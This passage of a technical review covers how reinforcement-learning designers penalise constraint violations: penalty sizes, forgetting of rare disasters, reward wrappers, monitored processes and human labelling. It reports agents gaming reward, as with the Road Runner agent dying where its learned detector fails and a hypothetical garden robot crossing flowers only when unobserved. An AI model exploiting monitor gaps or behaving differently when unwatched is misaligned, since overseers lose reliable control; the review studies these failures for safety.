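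Designers therefore need a penalty above a threshold they usually can't compute but below the level at which learning breaks down. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) write in *CSPO* that penalty methods need carefully tuned and often large weights, and that otherwise the agent becomes overly cautious or keeps violating the constraint. Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to be the best choice. Some algorithms search for it by adjusting the weight during training.

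## What happened when violations were penalised in practice?

Penalties have failed in three ways. Some were too small to outweigh what the agent gained from the violation. Others were so large that the agent stopped trying to do its task. And some violations were so rare that the agent never learned to avoid them, or learned and then forgot.

### Collision penalties that were too small

Many penalties in self-driving research are of the first kind. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues calculated how often a simulated car could crash before it would get more reward by staying parked. They used published reward functions and did not train any driving agents.

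One of these reward functions is for a car that has to cross an intersection. The car loses 0.01 per step of a fifth of a second, loses 10 if it collides and gains 1 if it gets across. Knox and colleagues estimated the return of three trips, without discounting:

- A successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway across returns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1.
- A car that stays put until the 20-second time limit returns −1.

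If p is the probability of getting across, driving and staying put are equally good when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives p = 0.835, so the car earns more reward by driving even if it crashes on 16% of its trips. To convert this to a distance, they count p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, plus half a trip for the crash itself. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car breaks even at one collision every 0.11 km.

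Nine of the ten reward functions they studied in detail allowed this kind of estimate. In seven of the nine, driving halfway and then crashing returned more than staying parked, so a car would do better to drive even if it was certain to crash. One of the seven was for a racing game, where a crash hurts nobody. In one case, the car received its speed in km/h as a reward ten times a second and lost 100 for hitting another vehicle. At 60 km/h, it would gain 100 in less than a fifth of a second. A crash also ended the episode, so the car lost the reward from the rest of its route, but a parked car received no reward.

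The strictest of the nine broke even at about one collision per km, 2,000 times the rate Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. If the car at the intersection should drive only when it is at least as safe as those drivers, who crash about once every 2,000 km, it should break even at 100,000 successful crossings per crash. Each successful crossing is worth 1.8 more than staying put, so the penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10.

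If a car still crashes often, a realistic penalty could teach it not to move, so designers have a reason to keep penalties low. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full size as the driving improves. Among the designers they contacted, all eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving researchers were still paying too little attention to reward design.

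### Penalties that were too large

These calculations show which behaviour a reward favours, but not what a trained agent does. In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained agents with a range of penalty weights and counted the violations.

Their rules cover sequences of actions. The rule against dithering, for example, forbids moving left, right, left, right, or the reverse. A single step doesn't show whether the agent has broken such a rule, so they used a finite automaton, a simple program that reads one move at a time and updates its state after each. Reaching a state that marks a violation lowers the agent's reward. The agent also observes the automaton's state, for the same reason that a delivery robot with a weekly budget of tramplings needs a counter.

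Two of the tests used simulated robots. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, lost reward for dithering with its joints. Reacher, a robot arm that has to touch a target, lost reward for using too much force. The table gives averages per episode with no penalty and with four increasing penalty weights.

| Penalty weight | Half-Cheetah: reward | Half-Cheetah: violations | Reacher: reward | Reacher: violations |
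|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1,459 | 80.6 | −6.28 | 0.59 |
| Smallest | 2,055 | 73.1 | −6.55 | 0.02 |
| Second | 2,524 | 62.3 | −5.28 | 0 |
| Third | 1,495 | 43.3 | −8.36 | 0 |
| Largest | 639 | 16.7 | −13.44 | 0 |

The second weight removed all of Reacher's violations, and the arm did slightly better at its task than with no penalty. The two larger weights could not reduce violations further and made the arm worse at reaching. No weight was ideal for Half-Cheetah. It ran best with the second weight, although rewards varied a lot between runs. At that weight, it still committed most of the violations. The largest weight removed about four fifths of the violations but reduced the runner's reward by more than half.

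Another rule for Reacher set the limit on force according to the distance from the target. The trained arm never broke this rule at any penalty weight, including zero, yet the largest weight lowered its reward from −5.93 to −11.40. This is probably because the penalty included a potential-based term, which lowered the agent's reward when it moved closer to a violation and raised it when it backed away. The weight also multiplied this term, so the term may have outweighed the task reward during training.

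Quint and colleagues also trained agents on three Atari games, for 10 million steps each, with weights of 0.001, 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01. They used at least 15 pairs of training and evaluation runs per setting. The next table compares an ordinary agent with the penalised agent that committed the fewest violations. "Overuse" means moving in the same direction four times in a row.

| Game and rule | Weight with fewest violations | Violations per 100 steps: ordinary → penalised | Score: ordinary → penalised |
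|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, overuse | 0.001 | 13.59 → 0.45 | 272 → 297 |
| Breakout, dithering | 0.001 | 0.12 → 0.0008 | 272 → 264 |
| Breakout, keep the paddle near the ball | 0.0025 | 13.40 → 6.15 | 272 → 315 |
| Seaquest, overuse | 0.01 | 9.74 → 2.71 | 2,250 → 1,859 |
| Seaquest, dithering | 0.01 | 1.61 → 0.08 | 2,250 → 1,609 |
| Space Invaders, overuse | 0.01 | 10.88 → 5.39 | 605 → 599 |
| Space Invaders, keep away from bullets | 0.005 | 0 → 0 | 605 → 629 |
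| Space Invaders, dithering | 0.01 | 0.53 → 0 | 605 → 595 |

A larger penalty did not reliably reduce violations. The largest weight gave the fewest violations in only four of the eight cases, and never in Breakout. Scores fell most in Seaquest, but they also varied widely between runs there. The improvements can't all be attributed to the penalty, because the penalised agents also observed the automaton's state.

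In earlier experiments, Quint and colleagues found that the best penalty weights were much smaller when the learning algorithm used prioritised replay, which trains more often on the experiences the agent predicted worst. The formulas for the smallest sufficient penalty depend only on the environment and the reward, but the weight that works best in practice also depends on the algorithm.

In Safety Gym, larger penalty weights lowered both the cost and the return. Agents that observed the automaton's state did better at every weight. Quint and colleagues also used an algorithm that adjusts the weight during training to keep the cost under a limit. On three of the wheeled-robot tasks, its agents earned about 3% or less of an unconstrained agent's return. They also committed far fewer violations, but mostly by making little attempt at the task.

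### What an agent gives up to comply

A penalty can work and still require a lot of resources. In *Direct Shape Optimization through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Viquerat, Rabault and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to design the cross-section of a wing. The agent places a few points, a program joins them into a smooth outline, and a fluid simulation calculates the lift and drag. The reward is the ratio of lift to drag, and each episode is a single design.

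Viquerat and colleagues wanted the shape to have about the same area as a cylinder of radius 1 (π, or about 3.14), so they subtracted |A − π|/π from the reward, where A is the shape's area. The best shape found with the penalty had an area of 3.18, compared with 2.73 without it, but its lift-to-drag ratio was about 30% lower. The penalty made little difference to the area for the first 2,000 designs, and the agent corrected it only once its reward had levelled off.

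The constraint may not account for the whole 30%. The penalty lowers the reward by only 0.13 for the smaller shape and 0.01 for the larger one. The larger shape therefore has the higher penalised reward only if the smaller one's lift-to-drag ratio is below about 0.4. If it was higher, the agent missed a better design. The learning curves come from a single training run, so chance could easily have affected the result.

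In *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Carmel and Katz (2023) greatly reduced undesirable behaviour with almost no loss of reward. Their method is for behaviour that an engineer can recognise but would struggle to define. They record what a trained agent does, label its actions as desirable or undesirable, and fit a decision tree (a flowchart of simple questions about the situation and the action) to these labels. They then train the agent again and reduce its reward whenever the tree classifies an action as undesirable.

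| Task | Undesirable behaviour | Models trained per setting | Reduction in its frequency | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data | Slowing down when the network is clear | 5 | About 60% | Same or higher |
| Traffic lights at a junction | Giving green to empty lanes while others are jammed | 3 | 89.4% | Higher |
| The game Snake | Turning away from the apple with no obstacle nearby | 4 | 93% | About 1.5% lower |

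The penalty reduced task performance so little because the undesirable behaviour was also bad for the task. A traffic light that gives green to an empty lane lets fewer cars through, so the original reward already discouraged this, and the penalty only helped the agent learn to avoid it. We can infer much less from these results about behaviour that the original reward encourages, such as crossing the flower bed.

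The form of the penalty may also limit its effect. Carmel and Katz multiply a positive reward by a factor below 1 and divide a negative one by the same factor, rather than subtracting a fixed amount. With a factor of 0.1, a reward of 5 becomes 0.5 and a reward of −1 becomes −10. A positive reward therefore never becomes negative, however small the factor. This might help explain why about 40% of the undesirable behaviour in Aurora remained, even though Carmel and Katz tried factors as low as 0.01. They attribute this to how common the behaviour was to begin with.

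The experiments also don't show whether the method can capture a judgement that nobody can write down. In Aurora, the labels came from a written rule that picked out periods of low delay in which the ratio of sent to received packets stayed below 1.2 for ten measurements in a row. The tree learned to split the data at 1.195 and 1.2.

### Disasters that the agent forgets

All these penalties were for things the agents did often. When a violation is rare, the agent can also forget what it learned about the penalty. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied this in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a neural network to estimate Q-values.

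A DQN usually trains on a store of recent experiences. Once the agent has learned to avoid a disaster, newer experiences gradually replace the old disasters in the store. With those examples gone, updates for other states can raise the value estimates for the dangerous states until the agent returns to them and has the same accident again. A Q-learner that stores a separate number for every state and action does not have this problem.

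Lipton and colleagues built a simple game to demonstrate this. The player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves about 0.01 left or right at each step, with some random noise. The reward is the player's position, so it increases as the player climbs, but going past either end means falling off and ending the episode. The best policy is to climb most of the way and stay a safe distance from the edge. A DQN learned this quickly, but with more training it began always moving right and fell off the edge. In a pole-balancing task that also has a perfect solution, a DQN eventually kept failing at a constant rate.

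Lipton and colleagues argue that a larger penalty wouldn't help, because the agent would forget it along with the disaster. They didn't test this with a range of penalties. Their remedy, called intrinsic fear, is a second neural network that estimates the probability F that a disaster will follow within a set number of steps. This network has its own permanent store of the states that came just before past disasters, which stays small because disasters are rare. Half of its training examples come from this store and half from safe states, however long ago the last disaster was. The agent then learns from the target

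r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

In the hill game, with λ = 40 and a warning period of 5 steps, every agent stopped falling within 14 runs. The results were less consistent on Atari games, where losing a life counted as a disaster. In Asteroids, the agents lost fewer lives and scored more. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, an ordinary DQN scored nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. But in Seaquest, the penalised agents scored more and died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been trading lives for points, which would mean that λ was too small.

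They also prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the fear network is accurate, the fear term lowers the agent's average reward per step by at most λε, where ε is the share of time that the original best policy spends in dangerous states. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. With λ = 40, the bound guarantees nothing once ε reaches 2.5%, because it is then at least 1, the largest loss possible.

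### Penalising the approach to a violation

Lipton and colleagues also tried training the DQN on its past disasters more often. This did no better than the ordinary DQN, which suggests that extra training on disasters isn't enough and that the agent also needs a warning before they happen.

The length of the warning period matters too. In the pole-balancing task, the researchers first tried a short one. Some agents then balanced the pole for millions of steps, while others kept failing. In the failing runs, the fear network predicted danger only in the last 5 moves before a failure, too late to save the pole, so the researchers used a period of 20 steps. Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the moment when failure becomes certain, but this penalty starts earlier, while the agent can still recover.

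If the designer knows where the limit is, a formula can provide the warning. Nilaksh, Ranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Barrier Functions Inspired Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, start from a function h that is positive inside the safe range and negative outside it. For a joint whose angle s should stay between −1 and 1, one choice is h = 1 − s². They add to the reward

(rate of change of h) + k × h

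where k is a positive constant. If the joint turns at speed v, the rate of change of h is −2sv. Suppose that k = 1 and the joint is at 0.9, close to its limit. If it is moving outwards at a speed of 0.5, the added reward is −0.9 + 0.19 = −0.71. If it is moving back at the same speed, the added reward is 0.9 + 0.19 = 1.09. A penalty for crossing the limit would be zero in both cases, so it would give the agent no reason to prefer one movement to the other.

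The first part is potential-based, apart from discounting and a constant factor. The second part keeps rewarding the agent for staying near the middle of the range, and can change which policy is best.

Nilaksh and colleagues tested their method on simulated walking robots, with ten random seeds for each. The agents learned 1.4 to 2.8 times as fast as with the ordinary reward, and the best needed about 50–60% as much effort for the same motion. They also trained a controller in simulation for a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. The controller trained with the added reward term followed commands without falling, while one trained for twice as long with the ordinary reward stumbled and fell.

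These results show that the graded term helps a robot learn and move smoothly, but they do not show that it prevents more violations than a penalty at the limit. Nilaksh and colleagues compared it only with the ordinary reward and did not report how often joints went past their limits. They also note that the method does not guarantee safety.

Quint and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty. Their graded version penalises the agent for approaching a violation and returns the penalty when it backs away. On the Atari games, the graded penalty gave the fewest violations in three of the eight cases, and in one of those three the ordinary agent also had none. In Safety Gym, it earned more reward for the same cost only when the penalty weight was small.

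## What access does a penalty need, and when is it missing?

The researchers in the previous experiments ran the training themselves, so they could subtract a penalty from the reward, but many developers can't. A common explanation is that reward shaping requires editing the environment's reward function, which would rule out penalties for anyone who can't change the environment's source code.

This is true in the mathematics, where the shaped reward R′ replaces the original R. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes reward shaping in this sense as a method that modifies the reward function. In practice, the code that computes R can stay as it is, because R′ only has to replace R before the learning algorithm uses the reward.

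### Three places to subtract a penalty

The reward passes from the environment to the training program, which stores it for the learning algorithm. A developer can subtract the penalty λc at any point along the way.

One place to add a penalty is the environment's source code. The owner of a simulated garden could add a line that subtracts 3 from the reward whenever the robot enters the flower bed.

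Another is a wrapper, a small program that sits between the environment and the training program. It passes the agent's actions on to the environment and changes the reward on its way back:

```
class PenaltyWrapper:
    step(action):
        state, reward, done, info = environment.step(action)
        c = cost(state, action, info)
        return state, reward - weight * c, done, info
```

`info` holds any extra facts that the environment reports about the step, and `cost` computes the cost signal c. With a weight of 3, the learning algorithm receives a reward of −4 instead of −1 for a step into the flower bed, without any change to the simulator's code.

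Wrappers are a standard tool. *Gymnasium* (2024) presents a software library that gives environments and training programs a common way to communicate. The Farama Foundation's *Reward Wrappers*, in the library's official documentation, describes a class for changing rewards before the learning code receives them. One example turns every reward r into 2r + 1. This class passes only the reward to the designer's function, which therefore can't distinguish a step onto the gravel from a step into the bed, since both give −1. A penalty wrapper has to handle the whole step, as in the code above.

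An older version of the Farama Foundation's page suggests using wrappers when "we do not have control over the reward". The Farama Foundation's *Implementing Custom Wrappers* gives the example of Reacher, a robot-arm task. Its version doesn't let users choose how heavily to weight large movements against reaching the target, but it reports the two terms separately, so a short wrapper can recombine them with the user's own weights. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), a wrapper replaces the entire reward function without modifying the simulator.

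The developer can also change rewards after the training program has stored them, which is called relabelling. Suppose the robot has trained with a penalty of 1.5 and still crosses the flowers. The owner can change the stored reward for each step into the bed from −2.5 to −4, as if the penalty had been 3. Q-learning can learn from the corrected records without any new trips, provided some of the old trips used the gravel. For algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, the developer must make the change before the next update.

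Developers working with physical robots often have no existing reward function to edit, because the physical world doesn't provide one. *RoboReward* (2026) notes that earlier work on real robots relied on people to supply the rewards or on hand-written reward functions. In *BEE* (2026), a robot that plugs in a phone or places a bowl gets a reward of 1 when the task is judged complete and 0 until then. For aligning a cloth, the reward depends on how much closer the cloth has moved to its target, as measured from camera images. A developer who has to write the whole reward can include a penalty from the start.

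So a developer doesn't need the source code, but does need:

- a way to change the reward before the algorithm uses it to update the agent
- a cost signal for each training step
- some knowledge of the reward's scale, to choose the weight λ
- the means and the permission to train the agent.

Any of these can be missing. Sometimes more labour or computing time can make up for it, and sometimes nothing can.

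### When there is no reward to change

A wrapper can't change the reward if none is provided. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) list nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulations. The first is that many systems are unsuitable for trial and error, so the agent has to learn from logs of how people or older controllers ran them. Such logs may record what happened at each step but not how good it was. In *From Novelty to Imitation*, Chaudhary and Behera (2025) point out that rewards for logged data can take a lot of effort to design and can be hard to obtain afterwards.

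Developers can often solve this problem with enough work, because they don't need a reward for every step. The method in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) starts with logs that contain no rewards. It selects a step, obtains its reward, and fits a model that estimates the remaining rewards. It favours steps whose estimated rewards are uncertain and from which the current policy can reach states that look valuable. The table gives the share of logged states that needed a label before the agent reached 95% of the return it achieved with all of them labelled.

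| Task | Logged steps | Chosen by the method | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 2 million | 0.20% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 4 million | 0.15% | 2.88% |
| Half-Cheetah | 200,000 | 0.71% | 7.06% |

In a small two-room environment with 15,000 logged steps, the method needed labels for 3.17% of the states.

These tests measured return and did not count violations, which may be harder to detect. If the robot slips into the flowers on 1 logged step in 10,000, a random sample of 6,000 steps contains 0.6 slips on average. The method would do better if it rated the edge of the flower bed as promising but uncertain. The tests don't show whether it would rate the edge that way.

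Rewards can also arrive too seldom. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from deep brain stimulation, which treats Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from electrodes in the brain. Newer devices can adjust the pulses to the patient's condition. The device in the study recorded brain signals every second, but the reward depended on a score for slowness of movement that was available only every 120 seconds. In 5 hours and 20 minutes, this gives 160 rewards and 19,200 observations without one.

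They fitted a simulation to data from one patient and compared ways of handling the gaps. The rewards are negative, so a number closer to zero is better.

| Treatment of the missing rewards | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Ignore the steps without rewards | −1,198 |
| Give them the lowest estimated reward | −1,205 |
| Estimate their rewards | −1,166 |
| Estimate their rewards cautiously, towards the low end | −1,124 |

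Estimating the rewards helped, but assuming the worst everywhere did slightly worse than discarding the data. No agent in the comparison received a reward every second, so we can't tell how much of the loss the estimates recovered.

Suppose doctors wanted to penalise strong stimulation because of its side effects. The penalty would be easy to compute, since the device sets the current itself (2.3 or 3.1 milliamps in this study). Information about the benefit is scarce, however, and an agent that learned from the penalty alone would always choose the weaker current.

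### Monitored decision processes

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent receives its reward after every step. In 2024, Simone Parisi and colleagues proposed monitored Markov decision processes for tasks where the agent doesn't always receive it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons a reward might be missing: the human supervisor has gone home, a sensor has failed or covers only part of the site, or the rewards are unavailable once the agent is in use.

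The environment still generates a reward r at every step, but a second process, the monitor, determines whether the agent receives it:

r̂ = r if the monitor reveals the reward, and r̂ = ⊥ if it hides it

The symbol ⊥ means the agent receives no number, which is different from receiving zero. The monitor has its own states, which the agent's actions can change, and it may add a positive or negative reward. The agent's goal is still to maximise its total reward, including the rewards it doesn't observe.

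*Beyond Optimism* (2024) illustrates this with an agent that has to reach the rightmost cell of a corridor. The agent learns what a cell is worth only after pressing a button that turns monitoring on, and monitoring reduces its total reward. The best policy is to walk right without pressing the button, but the agent has to press it at least once to find that out.

Treating an unknown penalty as no penalty changes what the robot learns in the garden example too. Suppose only the owner can tell whether the robot has trampled the flowers, and she watches half of its trips. If the training program records a penalty of zero whenever she is away, a penalty of 3 averages 1.5. This is below the threshold of 2, so the robot crosses the bed. If the robot can also tell whether she is there, it learns to cross only when she is away.

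The remedy is to mark the reward as unknown on the unwatched trips. Kazemipour and colleagues propose an algorithm that averages only the rewards the agent has received for each action in each state of the environment, whatever the monitor was doing. In the garden, this average would include the full penalty of 3, so the robot would go round even when nobody was watching.

This works only if the owner watches some of the crossings. If the agent can never observe one of the rewards, Kazemipour and colleagues call the process unsolvable, because no amount of experience can guarantee the best policy. (*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a process "hopeless" if its rewards are never observable.) In Kazemipour and colleagues' example, going right leads to a snake, going up leads to gold, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more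 than the gold, but the agent can never find out which. Their algorithm first tries to observe every reward it can, then assumes the lowest possible value for the rest, so the agent chooses the gold.

On four dozen benchmarks, the algorithm learned faster than an earlier one, and it learned the cautious policy when some rewards were unobservable. For a developer worried about violations, assuming the worst works like an automatic penalty on any action whose reward the monitor never reveals. But it also keeps the agent away from harmless actions whose rewards are unobserved, which could include the gravel path.

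### When nothing detects the violation

A developer may have the full reward and still not know when the agent has broken a rule. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, warns that reward terms based on measurements leave unmeasured conditions unprotected. A program can compute the distance between two objects from their positions, but it needs other evidence to tell whether a surface is clean. If a cleaning robot has only position sensors, the developer can't penalise it for leaving dirt behind, because there is no measurement of dirt to multiply by λ.

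Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give examples of things that an industrial control system usually can't observe, such as wear on a robot's motors and joints or the build-up of deposits in pipes. They also found that violations are likely to be very rare in a system's logs, and that operators often take safety constraints for granted without writing them down. When constraints are unwritten, better equipment doesn't help until somebody has asked the operators what they are.

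Even when a constraint violation can be measured, the measurement may come late. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) note that the effects of a medical treatment may show only hours or months later. A developer can keep the records and relabel them when the result comes in, but then has to work out which of many decisions caused the harm.

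Some of these gaps can be closed by paying for a camera that reveals dirt or an inspector who looks inside a pipe. But if a log from last year contains no evidence of a violation, spending money now won't add it.

Researchers have made progress on judging robots from video. *Event2Reward* (2026) used a learned reward model to train real robots on three precise insertion tasks. After 30 minutes of training, the robots succeeded in 60.0% of attempts on average, compared with 37.8% with the best earlier reward model. These figures measure success at the task, so a robot that scratches the socket while plugging something in may score just as well.

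### What it costs to have people label violations

If no sensor can detect a violation, a person may still recognise it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, measured how much human time this takes. They had a person watch an agent learn Atari games and block any action that would lead to a "catastrophe", such as moving the paddle in Pong too close to the bottom of the screen. They then trained a neural network on the person's decisions so that it could take over.

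They estimate the time a person has to spend as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time needed per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the network needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, for a total of about 4.4 hours.

The multiplier ρ was so small because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the person had started with an agent that already behaved this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days around the clock, or 333 eight-hour days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to find, Saunders and colleagues expected an agent to need about 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from. They estimated that supervising it would take a year or more.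 At 0.8 seconds per frame, that many frames would take two and a half years of nonstop supervision.

Labelling only selected steps can save a lot of time. The log for the large maze that Zhang and colleagues used has 4 million steps. If a person can judge an isolated step in 0.8 seconds, as quickly as Saunders and colleagues' supervisor judged successive frames of Pong, labelling every step would take 37 days, while labelling 0.15% of them would take 80 minutes. But this saving requires an existing log, because someone supervising a live agent has to wait for violations to happen.

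Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the labels could support a penalty without any blocking. After the human supervision ended, a comparison agent could take catastrophic actions but received a large penalty for them. The penalty exceeded the agent's best possible score by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner. The agent caused far fewer catastrophes than an unsupervised one, but it never stopped causing them.

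To find out why, they counted how often a trained Pong agent still tried to enter the forbidden zone while the network was blocking it. It tried about once every 80 episodes. The rate fell to about once every 330 episodes when they switched off further learning, and to zero when they also made the agent always take its most likely action. Making the agent do this while it was still learning didn't help. The agent had evidently been forgetting the penalty as it learned, the problem Lipton and colleagues studied with intrinsic fear.

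A cost signal learned from human labels can also have gaps that the agent learns to exploit. In Road Runner, losing a life at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, which is worth more points than struggling through the second. Saunders and colleagues counted every death on the first level as a catastrophe. After 16 million frames, their agent learned to run along the top of the screen, wait in the corner and let the Coyote kill it there, where the network trained on the human labels failed to recognise the danger. The agent's death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the network, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

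The network blocked every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, where the forbidden events were easy to recognise. In these games, a few hours of human time produced a reliable penalty signal.

### Treating a human intervention as a sign of error

People who train robots often stand by to take over the controls. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) bases a penalty on when they do so. Its robot arm starts with a policy that imitates 20 human demonstrations, and reinforcement learning adds small corrections to it. An operator takes over when a movement seems likely to cause failure, damage or a situation from which the robot can't recover.

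When this happens, the method lowers the reward of the steps just before:

r̃(t − i) = r(t − i) − λρ^i, for i = 0, 1, …, I − 1

Here t is the last step before the operator took over, and I is the number of steps that receive a penalty. The decay factor ρ (unrelated to the ρ in the labelling formula) is between 0 and 1, so earlier steps, which are less likely to have caused the problem, lose less. Iavorskaia and colleagues used λ = 0.05, ρ = 0.6 and I = 3, so the last three steps, counting back from t, lose 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018. Those steps have already happened when the operator reacts, so penalising them is a form of relabelling.

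The method needs neither a sensor for the error nor a definition of it, because the operator judges whether anything looks dangerous, including possible damage to the parts. However, a person has to be present during training, which lasted up to 45 minutes per task.

Iavorskaia and colleagues tested the method with a real robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a peg into a hole and routing a cable round an obstacle before plugging it in. The imitated policy succeeded in 28% to 70% of attempts, depending on the task. After training, the success rate was 88% to 100%.

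The robot also learned by imitating the operator's corrections, so most of this improvement can't be credited to the penalty. An ablation removed one component at a time on the easier version of the peg task. The complete method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, the robot reached 92% and still hadn't settled after 30 minutes, and the operator had to keep intervening. Without imitating the corrections, it reached only 20%. The penalty helped a good deal on this task, though less than imitating the corrections did.

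The penalty is much too small to outweigh a real benefit from a rough movement. One intervention reduces the robot's reward by 0.098 in total, and only the first two in an episode count, so it can lose at most 0.196. The reward is 10 for success and −2 for failure. With a discount factor of 0.97, succeeding one step (a seventh of a second) sooner can be worth up to 0.3. If a rough movement saved even one step, the robot could get more reward by making it and accepting the intervention. Iavorskaia and colleagues deliberately kept the penalty small so that it wouldn't overwhelm the reward for success. The robot can learn from the penalty which movements tend to go wrong, but its incentive to avoid them has to come from the final reward.

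A three-step penalty window lasts 0.43 seconds at the robot's control rate, so if an operator needs a second to notice a mistake and react, the penalty falls only on steps after the mistake. A longer window would include the mistake but also penalise more steps that were not mistakes.

### When the scale of the reward is unknown

A penalty of 3 keeps the robot off the flowers only because the robot loses just 1 point per step. If the manufacturer had set the reward at 100 for each delivery and −10 for each step, the same trip through the flowers would gain the robot 20 points, and a penalty of 3 would be too small to prevent it.

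A developer with a wrapper can usually solve this problem with little effort, by recording the rewards that pass through it or by using the Minmax rule of Nangue Tasse and colleagues. But training programs often rescale rewards too, so it matters whether the penalty is added before or after the rescaling.

Many programs clip rewards, replacing anything below −1 with −1 and anything above 1 with 1. With clipping, the robot gets −1 for each ordinary step and 1 for the step to the door, so crossing the bed returns 0 and the gravel path returns −2. If a wrapper subtracts a penalty of 3 before the clipping, the step into the bed becomes −4 and clipping turns it back into −1, so the penalty has no effect, however large it is. If the wrapper subtracts the penalty after the clipping, crossing returns −3 and the robot takes the gravel path.

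Saunders and colleagues ran into this limit in Space Invaders, where the catastrophe was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers. Their learning algorithm clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1, so no penalty could exceed the total reward an agent might collect in a game. An agent that lost 1 for damaging a barrier and then hit two more invaders would still have a net gain. They suggest modifying the algorithm to handle larger rewards, which a developer with access to the training program could do.

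Normalising the reward before applying the penalty causes a subtler problem, because it changes how severe the penalty is relative to the reward. The Farama Foundation offers a wrapper that divides every reward by a running estimate of how widely the discounted totals vary. If the divisor is 5, the robot's gain of 2 from crossing shrinks to 0.4, and a penalty of 3 applied afterwards is as severe as a penalty of 15 in the original units. The divisor also depends on the agent's past behaviour, so the effective penalty can drift during training even though λ stays the same. Applying the penalty before normalisation keeps it in proportion to the reward.

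The scale of the reward can also change because people change their minds about what to optimise. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report that system owners often don't have a clear picture of what they want to optimise, and discover other metrics that matter once an agent has started to improve the first one. Each new term in the reward can raise or lower what the agent gains from a violation, so a penalty that was large enough may become too small.

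### When nobody can retrain the agent

A penalty affects an agent only through updates to its policy. If a company buys a delivery robot whose parameters no longer change, adding a wrapper that subtracts 1,000 from the reward for every trampled flower will not change the robot's behaviour.

A company can resume training a robot with a penalty if it has the robot's parameters, a suitable training program and an environment to train in. Mujtaba and colleagues describe retraining as costly and slow. Their own agents, which play text-based adventure games, needed several hours of training per game, which is partly why the team tested them on only 10 of the 30 games in the benchmark's test set. If the supplier provides only a sealed device or access over the internet, the company can't apply a penalty and has to steer the agent's choices from outside or ask the supplier to retrain it.

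An agent may not have permission to act on a system even when the technology is available. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that a system's owners usually require a minimum level of performance before they let a learning agent control it. Real systems also have no separate training environment, so the agent has to act safely while it is still learning. But an agent without prior knowledge can learn from a penalty that an action is forbidden only by trying that action or a similar one. A power company, for example, is unlikely to let an agent overheat a transformer several times so that it learns not to.

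An agent can make these mistakes in a simulator, if someone can build one. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues name data-centre cooling plants and the handling of soft objects as too complex to model properly. Logs of past operation are another substitute, but they will contain few violations if the operators were careful.

The same difficulties return when the rules change after training. Mujtaba and colleagues stress that acceptable behaviour differs between communities and uses. An agent trained with one set of penalties has those choices built into its policy. If the garden's owner decides that the robot may cross the bed in winter but must stay off the lawn, the old penalty wrongly punishes crossing the bed in winter and doesn't cover the lawn.

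A developer who expects changes can prepare for some of them. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe methods that train a policy for a whole range of limits, so that the user can choose how strict to be after training. This covers a change in how many violations the user will tolerate, but not a new kind of violation. For a new rule about the lawn, the owner has to relabel old trips or collect new ones, and then train the robot again. Relabelling takes less work, and it will work if the robot recorded its position on every trip. If the new rule is about noise and the robot never recorded sound, the owner has to collect new trips.

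## Does constrained training do better than a fixed penalty?

With a fixed penalty, the developer chooses the weight λ before training, and a weight that suits one task may be useless or harmful in another. In constrained training, the developer instead sets a limit on violations, and the training program adjusts λ until the agent meets that limit. This usually takes less tuning, but other penalty designs sometimes do as well or better. The limit also applies only to the average across episodes, so single episodes can go far over it.

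### A limit on violations

In a constrained Markov decision process, the environment reports a cost at every step as well as a reward. The problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

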